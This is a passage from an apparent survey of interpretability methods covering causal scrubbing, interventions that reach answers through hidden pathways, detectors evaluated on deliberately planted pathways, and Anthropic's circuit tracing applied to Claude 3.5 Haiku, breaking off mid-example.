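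Another reply is that an explanation can be acceptable even if it holds only for a limited range of inputs, because models do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The explanation should then state its range, in this case the inputs where X1 equals X2. The author responds that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make X2 the cause. Stating the range, as Pîslar and colleagues do by dividing up the inputs, warns users where an explanation may fail, but it can't correct a wrong claim about the cause within that range.

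The same ambiguity arises in Alpaca. When the bounds are always 5.49 and 8.49, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is above 5.49" are true of the same prompts. Testing on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 separates these two explanations. But both pairs of bounds are 3.00 apart, so "the price is above the upper bound minus 3.00" still matches the first explanation on every prompt. Only the main experiment, which varied the distance between the bounds, can rule that out.

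*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends choosing new inputs where the proposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. This is difficult because someone first has to think of the shortcuts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs is still a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

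## Balanced brackets: testing an explanation by resampling activations

An interchange intervention changes one fact inside the network and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. But an explanation also implies that many swaps should change nothing. If a part of Alpaca records only whether the price is above the lower bound, its activations should be interchangeable between any two prompts where that is true. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general test built from such swaps. The test makes as many of the swaps permitted by the explanation as possible in a single run and measures how much worse the network performs.

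The main example is a small transformer that classifies whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and it outputs its answer at a marker before the first bracket. It is right on 99.99% of random strings.

Earlier work had suggested that the network reads the string from right to left and makes two checks. The first is whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds. The second is whether, counting from the right, there are at least as many closing brackets as opening ones at every point. A string is balanced if it passes both.

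According to this explanation, one head in the first layer, which we can call the proportion head, computes, for each position, the share of brackets from there to the end that are opening ones. Two later heads, the counting heads, pass on the result of the first check, which depends on the share at the first bracket. Another head in the last layer, the depth head, checks whether the share is above one half at any position.

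### One allowed swap and one forbidden swap

Suppose the network has to judge the string (()). Two other strings each pass one of the checks:

| String | Starts with "(" and has equal numbers | Never short of closing brackets, from the right | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
|)( | yes | no | no |
|)) | no | yes | no |

If the counting heads encode only the result of the first check, we may replace their output on `(())` with their output on `)(`, because both strings get the same result. We may not use their output on `))`, which gets a different result. For the depth head, we may use the output on `))` but not the output on `)(`.

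A single run can therefore combine the counting heads' output on `)(` with the depth head's output on `))`. Neither string is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced".

### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing applies this reasoning to the whole network, working backwards from the output:

1. Describe the network and the explanation as graphs of parts that feed into one another, and match each part of the explanation to a part of the network.
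2. Pick a random reference input and note its correct label.
3. Start at the network's output. For each part that feeds into it and has a match in the explanation, pick a random input that gives the matching part of the explanation the same value as the reference does.
4. Pick one more input, with no restrictions, and use its activations for all the unmatched parts that feed into the output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each matched part, using the input just chosen for it as the new reference, until every path has reached the network's input.
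6. Run the network forward on this mixture, compare its answer with the label from step 2, and average the error over many repetitions.

This procedure needs no state map, because the explanation has to specify which inputs count as the same at each part, but not how the activations encode the difference. Each path through the network also gets its own inputs. If one activation feeds two later parts, scrubbing can give them different values, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same value. Testing the most detailed explanation of the bracket network mixes up to 51 inputs in one run. The number of inputs can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, which makes the method slow.

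Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objects that this tests whether the network would work equally well without the part, whereas an explanation that leaves out the part only implies that its activations carry no relevant information about the current input. The average may also fall outside the range of activations the network normally produces, which makes the network's behaviour hard to predict. Setting activations to zero can also make a part look useless if the network has a backup that takes over when that part outputs zero. Replacing the part's activations with those from another input would give the rest of the network wrong information without triggering the backup, and so reveal that the network had been relying on the part.

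### Scoring the bracket explanations

The error measure is the loss, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The score places the scrubbed network's loss between two extremes:

recovered performance = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original) × 100%

L_original, the loss of the untouched network, is 0.0003. L_random, its loss when each answer is compared with the label of a randomly chosen string, is 4.30. A scrubbed loss of 0.30 therefore gives 4.00/4.30, or 93%.

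Chan and colleagues began with a simple explanation and then made it more accurate or more detailed:

| Explanation | Loss | Recovered performance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the counting heads check only for equal numbers, and the depth head makes the second check | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but the counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
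| C: as B, and the counting heads use only the first bracket and the proportion head's output there | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as B, and the depth head combines a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with a corrected share of opening brackets | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: C and E together, with the proportion head's output described by a formula | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The step from A to B shows how the method can improve an explanation. A allows the counting heads' output on )(() to replace their output on a balanced string, because both strings have as many opening as closing brackets. But these heads also react to the closing bracket at the start, so the network often wrongly answers "unbalanced" after the swap. The score of 88% did not reveal that a check was missing. Forbidding such swaps cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

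The 88% score for C is weaker evidence for the proportion head than it looks. When Chan and colleagues replaced that head's output with its output on a completely random string, the score was still 84%, so only about four points depend on the explanation's account of this head.

D does badly partly because the test is very strict here. The depth head now receives activations from up to 40 different strings, one for each position, and a hint of imbalance from any of them is enough to change the answer. D also loses points because the proportion head attends slightly to the brackets before each position. E allows for this and recovers seven more points.

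It is hard to say whether 72% is a good score for F. Only 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, which the formula turns into a score of 87%. D, E and F all score lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed network gives confident answers, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. Its answers under F are right for 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". F evidently captures something about the network, but the score doesn't mean that it accounts for 72% of the mechanism.

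### Completing a repeated name

Chan and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has occurred earlier, a model that reads "Mrs. Durs" can predict "ley". In the usual account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

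In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. This figure is not comparable with the bracket scores, because here 0% means the loss when the model's two induction heads receive a different text. Chan and colleagues got higher scores when they separately tested the three kinds of information that an induction head uses. They got 90% for the token it copies, 79% for the record of preceding tokens and 51% for the current token it tries to match. The errors added up when they tested all three at once.

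Letting the induction heads compare three tokens in a row and use information from more of the first layer raised the score to 86%. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of what the heads depended on.

### Errors that cancel

An explanation with a perfect score can still be wrong. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases using small artificial systems whose workings they knew. The method did well in their first experiment, where the system added four digits in a fixed order. They tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order. Those equivalent to the true order had practically no loss, and the loss grew with the number of additions an explanation got wrong.

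Another of their systems was supposed to add up a list of numbers but always gave an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation was that the system ignores this last number.

Scrubbing may then replace the last number with the one from any other list. For lists that begin 3, 5, 4, there are four equally likely cases:

| Last number | Replacement | Correct sum | System's answer after the swap | Error |
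|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as without swaps. With random labels it is 6, so the recovered performance is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%. Yet the swap changes the system's answer in half of the cases, making one answer better and another worse by the same amount.

This can happen only if the system makes mistakes that a swap can correct, so Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with networks that do a task badly. They also recommend looking at the error on each input. Comparing each scrubbed answer with the system's original answer would expose this false explanation.

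A researcher may still use the average to study only why a network does well on the whole, because a stricter comparison would also require an explanation of every random fluctuation in its answers. In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may determine how well the network does on another.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, replied to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that the method derives one demanding prediction from an explanation, and that false explanations can yield true predictions. Shlegeris suggested also looking for the permitted swaps that lower the score the most. In the example, we could replace each last number with 1. The errors would then be 2 and 4, averaging 3, and the score would fall to 75%.

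Such a search would also help with a problem in the bracket experiments. Chan and colleagues made D more detailed by dividing the depth head's input at each position into several parts and taking these from different strings. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although it should have fallen or stayed the same, since more detail permits more swaps. It rose because mixing several strings diluted the stray hints of imbalance that each carried. Chan and colleagues did not accept this as a real improvement, because the more detailed explanation also permits taking all the parts from the same string, which brings back the lower score.

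### Explanations that say too little

The safest way to get a high score is to make no specific claims. If the explanation is that every part of the network matters and depends on the complete input, it permits no swaps between different inputs, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original and scores 100%.

Less extreme versions are easy to overlook. Suppose an explanation matches a large piece of a network to a single step called "sort the list". Scrubbing can test whether the piece sorts, but not whether it uses insertion sort or bubble sort, since both give the same result. Scrubbing could distinguish them if the explanation listed the separate passes. Scheurer and colleagues point out that when a step has an obvious algorithm, people easily assume that the test has confirmed that algorithm.

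Scrubbing also can't distinguish two facts that always occur together in the data, such as the two equal inputs in the previous section. If they only tend to occur together, a mistaken explanation scores only slightly lower. Some networks also contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them can seem complete.

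### Where the tests disagree

Causal scrubbing checks only the final answer, as does interchange intervention accuracy, although the full definition of causal abstraction also compares intermediate states. Palumbo and colleagues' component equivalence takes a third approach and compares each step directly. A tiny network illustrates the differences. It stores its input x, which is 0 or 1, in two places, P and Q, and outputs their average. A third place, R, always holds 0 and has no effect.

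| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Step-by-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| P copies x, and the output copies P | fails | fails | passes |
| P and Q copy x, the output is their average, and R also copies x | passes | passes | fails |
| Every part, including the output, just keeps everything it receives | passes | fails | fails |

The first explanation leaves out Q. On ordinary runs, P always equals x and the output always equals P, so every step matches the explanation. But scrubbing replaces the omitted Q with its value from a random input. If x is 1 and the random input is 0, the output becomes 0.5 instead of 1. An interchange intervention that copies P from a run on 0 into a run on 1 also gives 0.5, although the explanation predicts 0.

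The second explanation adds a false claim about R. Since nothing depends on R, no test of the output can detect the error. A direct comparison detects it, because no state map can turn a constant 0 into both values of x.

The third explanation computes nothing. It passes scrubbing because it allows no informative swaps, but the other two tests require the explanation itself to produce an answer. The full definition of causal abstraction rules out all three explanations.

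The strictest test may not always be the best. The first explanation describes a real mechanism that produces the right answer on every ordinary input. That may be enough for some purposes, but not for predicting what happens when someone changes P.

The tests also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, where tiny differences in motion soon become large, and the explanation is the same simulation with less precise numbers. Each step matches almost perfectly, but after enough steps the two outputs no longer resemble each other. The explanation has a small error when compared step by step but fails a test of the final output.

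A description can also pass a step-by-step comparison trivially. *Research agenda*, a 2023 proposal for a general theory of simplified descriptions of computations, requires this kind of match at every step. A complete copy of the network meets this requirement, and so does a description with only one state, which never changes. The proposal therefore adds that a good description should be as small as possible and help predict the aspects of the output that matter.

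### Use since 2022

The team that developed causal scrubbing stopped doing interpretability research a few months later, partly because the method kept showing that the team's explanations were incomplete. Relatively little work has built directly on the algorithm, in part because it takes a lot of computation and because nobody has established what score an explanation needs before people can rely on it. Causal scrubbing did help inspire ACDC, which automatically searches for the parts of a network involved in a task.

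Causal scrubbing is still a point of reference in 2026. Asiaee lists it among the tests based on interventions, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) credits it with raising the standard for such tests. Current explanations often fall short of it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that did not fully pass causal scrubbing, even though they came from networks with few connections, which should be easier to explain than ordinary ones. In early results, meeting even one of the method's two requirements was much harder than passing a test that sets everything outside the circuit to its average.

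The paper uses the easier test, despite the problems with averages. It argues that unnatural activations should usually make a network perform worse, so they are unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. The researchers also removed the parts they considered relevant and confirmed that the network could no longer do the task.

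## Grammar and pronouns: swaps that give the right answer by the wrong route

Causal scrubbing takes every activation from a real run, but activations that are each ordinary can still form a strange combination. This can also happen with any swap that replaces only part of a state. For example, if one activation tracked a person's height and another tracked their weight, a swap could combine an adult's height with a newborn's weight.

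The network then continues from a state outside its natural distribution, the range of activations it produces on ordinary inputs. It may still give the answer that the explanation predicts, but through a hidden pathway, meaning parts of the network that do nothing on ordinary inputs. This success raises the score like any other, even though it isn't evidence of how the network normally reaches the answer.

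### A direction that matters only during a swap

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x through three hidden neurons:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output always equals x, and h3 carries it there. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swaps have these results:

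| What we swap | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The sum h1 + h2 is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. A swap along the halfway direction raises this sum by 4, adding 2 to each neuron. This sets h2 to 2, a value no input can produce, and h2 is counted twice in the output. Neither neuron carries the signal on ordinary inputs, but the swap changes the answer exactly as swapping h3 would. Distributed alignment search learns directions only from their effect on the output, so its objective doesn't favor h3 over the halfway direction.

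Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives an object. Each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called an MLP, in addition to attention. In this model, the MLP condenses the activity of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity don't affect the rest of the model. The researchers searched for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, both in the ninth layer's MLP and in the residual stream after it. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

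| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Swapping one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of that direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot influence the model. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar check, which used the part of it that the name-copying attention heads read.

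They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so training could not have put it there. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They advise searching in the residual stream and not relying on the final output alone.

### An illusion, or a fact about networks?

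Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected that label. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) treat such directions as real features of how networks spread information over neurons.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, only changes to 2 × h2 + h3 affect the output, so the effective part of the h3 direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swapped along this shorter direction, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would classify even h3 as an illusion.

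The counterexample depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. At full length, the swap gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because a network with a single output has only one effective direction. The check therefore can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here. In rotated coordinates, the network computes x − x + x, and the misleading direction carries one of the copies of x.

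The more important disagreement is over real models. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because the direction it found changes 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these sentences right. They add that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that one part of a model rarely decides an answer alone and that three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

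Makelov and colleagues also found such directions for facts, like the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions came from a single pair of facts and wasn't tested on any others. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer.

Even so, Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry behind the effect will be common. It remained unclear how often a search that does well on new inputs depends on a hidden pathway.

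### How far swaps take a network from its ordinary states

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows that these methods normally push a network's states outside their natural distribution. Suppose the network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every swap.

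Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods of altering activations in language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes them as a mixture of a few features. The third is the learned swap in Alpaca's price task. In each case, the altered activations were further from the ordinary ones than two ordinary samples were from each other. This alone doesn't invalidate any result, as Grant and colleagues stress.

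A departure is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on the rest of the network. Changing h1 in the three-neuron network is one example. Another is changing a value from 3 to 7 when later layers use only its sign. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output can mislead someone studying the layers in between, even though it doesn't affect the answer.

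The harmful cases involve parts of the network that become active only after the intervention. In one example, a unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is 0 on every ordinary state. The state (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class B. Adding the average difference between classes A and B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit's value 0.5. The network now outputs A, the intended answer, but only because of a unit that is inactive when the network classifies a real A.

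Such a state can also have effects that the test misses. Grant and colleagues added a context value to the example. After the intervention, a context value of 0.8 changes the answer to a third class, C, which never happens with an ordinary state. A researcher who tested the intervention only with lower context values would see nothing wrong.

To keep swapped states closer to ordinary ones, they add a penalty when training the alignment:

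penalty = ½ × (distance between ĥ and h*)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and h*)

Here ĥ is the state after the swap, and h* is the average of ordinary states in which the variables already have the values the swap should produce. In Alpaca, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained alignments on a version of the penalty alone instead of on the network's answers. The distance between swapped and ordinary states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. These alignments also worked better on unfamiliar classes.

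The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

### Planting pathways where the answer is known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps took the wrong route, so nobody can check a method that claims to detect them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four existing models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

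The two tasks have simple answers. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In the gender task, it has to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", not "she". The prompts in a pair differ only in the number or gender of the subject. An intervention on one prompt succeeds if it makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

Each altered model contained 24 planted units in a layer after the intervention. A unit takes a weighted sum of that layer's input at the last word and becomes active only above a threshold:

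activity = max(0, weighted sum − threshold)

Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest sum that any prompt in the experiment produced. If the highest sum is 4.0, the threshold might be 4.2. The unit therefore stays inactive on every prompt and doesn't affect the model's answers, but it can change an answer if an intervention pushes the sum past the threshold. Half of the units respond to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, and the other half to directions in which they hardly vary.

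The planted units acted on the answer in four ways:

- Silent: new units influence the next word directly.
- Hijacked: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, each limited to values that it also takes on ordinary prompts, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen could switch the pathways on and off, so they ran each intervention both ways. They called an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer with the pathways on and the opposite answer with them off. They tested 928 setups with different models, layers and pathways, for a total of 1,405,500 interventions. These included swaps of the whole state at one word, average differences of various strengths, and learned directions.

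### Looking at the swapped state, and looking further on

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The two obvious detectors measure how unusual the activations are at the intervention. One measures the distance to the nearest ordinary state. The other, local PCA, fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest ordinary states and measures the distance from that surface. On the gender task, both did worse than guessing in every model, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46. On the agreement task, they scored between 0.20 and 0.62.

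Swaps that gave the right answer through the wrong mechanism were often closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the detector would not be safe, because its scores on agreement in Pythia-6.9B were mostly above 0.5.

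For their own test, they record the range of each neuron after the point of intervention in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each of these neurons to its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If the preference is normally about 4 and clamping reduces it from 5 to 1, the score is (5 − 1)/4, or 1. A change that does not affect the later layers scores 0.

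A variant moves each layer's activations towards nearby ordinary ones, then clamps them. The table gives AUROC among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, where single units leave their normal range.

| Model and task | Local PCA, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Variant, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
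| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

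Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 whenever single units left their range, partly because of how Liu and Chen defined the label. They defined it by switching the pathway off, and clamping a silent planted unit to its ordinary range does almost the same thing, since it holds the unit at 0. They therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test, on which clamping is unreliable. The variant helps in most of the larger models, but no detector they tried works on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

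The individual scores are also not reliable to two decimal places. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC dropped by 0.21. They report averages over many setups for this reason.

### Learned alignments find the planted routes

Liu and Chen also tested Makelov's worry directly by training distributed alignment search on models that contained both the planted pathways and the model's own mechanism. On the gender task with visible pathways, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer in 81% to 100% of the search's successes, depending on the model and the pathway.

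On agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In most cases, the search used in-range pathways much less often.

They then made the genuine route harder to use by barring the search from the 32 main directions of variation at the place of the intervention, and from the direction that an ordinary search had found in the unaltered model. The restricted search still changed 8% to 26% of answers on the gender task with visible pathways. At least three quarters of those changes depended mainly on the planted pathways, and in GPT-2 small all of them did. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways could have concluded that the model stores gender in the remaining directions.

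In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen tried a penalty for unusual activations in later layers. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered the ordinary search's success rate from 94–98% of examples to 87–89%. The share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways fell from nearly all to less than 5%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

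The way people train alignments may encourage such results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that swapping only a learned part of a state often has a larger effect than swapping all of it. This can happen whenever the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction raises the output by 4, the perpendicular direction in the plane of h1 and h2 lowers it by 4, and h3 raises it by 4. Swapping everything therefore raises the output by 4, but leaving out the direction that lowers it raises the output by 8.

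The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it favours parts of the activation whose effects are normally offset by other parts that the swap leaves unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of a complete swap, most of the excess effect disappeared. An unusually large effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

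### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen used the clamping test to study how often hidden pathways matter in models that nobody has altered, because they could no longer check the answer by switching a pathway off. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer.

For ordinary swaps, average differences and unrestricted searches, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task. The rate was similarly low for the restricted search in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples when only one main direction was excluded, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The model probably encodes the information in more than a few directions, so the search could still find some of it.

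The low rates are evidence mainly against visible pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when each activation stayed within its ordinary range. A model could therefore rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values without raising the rate. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position.

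Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, about 30% of the restricted search's successes were suspicious, 49 of 154 with one main direction off limits and 47 of 155 with four. On gender, 10 of 71 were suspicious with one direction off limits and 8 of 69 with four. All the suspicious successes came from interventions at the last word, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. They involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but had left their usual range.

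The 30% is a share of successes, and the restricted search succeeded on only 6% of examples, so about 2% of all its attempts were suspicious successes. The figure applies to a search that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. Swaps of the whole state at the same place produced no suspicious cases, and unrestricted searches produced 2 in 808, so the figure is not evidence against ordinary methods. It is a good reason to inspect results from restricted searches before citing them as evidence of where a model stores something.

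The figure also doesn't prove that these successes took a wrong route. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, there is no known answer to compare them with. Clamping can exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. The normal ranges also come from the same short, formulaic prompts as the interventions, so a value that counts as abnormal here might be common on other text.

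## Claude 3.5 Haiku: using a second, simpler network as the explanation

In the earlier cases, researchers proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in a network. When a large language model answers an ordinary question, nobody may know which algorithm to propose. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a different approach, called circuit tracing. They trained a second network to do part of the model's work using components that people can interpret, and treated its steps as hypotheses about the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it, largely on a research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

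### Replacing neurons with readable features

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Each layer has a block of neurons called an MLP. A transcoder is a network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the same input, using a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the use of transcoders to trace circuits, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

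Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer n:

- feature activations: aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)
- rebuilt MLP output: ŷₙ = D₁→ₙa₁ + D₂→ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙaₙ

Here xₙ is the residual stream, E and D are learned weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₙ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers. It also penalises active features to keep their number low.

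The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its error was 11.5%.

### Why the outputs agree exactly

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its attention layers still work normally, but each layer's reconstruction error changes the input to the next, so errors build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs in three ways:

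1. It uses the attention patterns that the original model produced on this prompt.
2. It also keeps the original run's scaling factors for normalisation.
3. At every layer and token position, it adds a constant error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the rebuilt one.

The first two changes make the interactions between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The third makes all activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

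This match is guaranteed by construction, however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder with no features would match exactly, because the error terms would then supply the complete MLP outputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the exact match to error terms that absorb whatever the transcoder misses.

A replacement that matches the original on one prompt can still respond differently to a change. Suppose one step of the original computes x², and the replacement computes 3x − 1. If x is 3 on our prompt, the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 8, so we add an error term of 1 to make them match. If we then change x to 4 and keep the error term fixed, the original gives 16, but the corrected replacement gives 11 + 1 = 12.

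Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two networks' responses to such changes match. A correct output is not enough to establish it, as was also true in the earlier tests that replaced one step of a network with a step of its explanation.

### From Dallas to Austin

The features active on a prompt form an attribution graph. Its nodes are these features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The arrow from a feature s to a target t has the weight

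A = (activation of s) × (linear effect of s on t)

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit of activation on a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them has a weight of 2. The weights of a target's incoming arrows add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to automate much of this grouping.

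Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The two paths meet at "say Austin". A shortcut also bypasses "Texas". The graph describes the replacement network, so at this stage the two-step route was only a hypothesis about Haiku.

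They then tested the hypothesis in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals.

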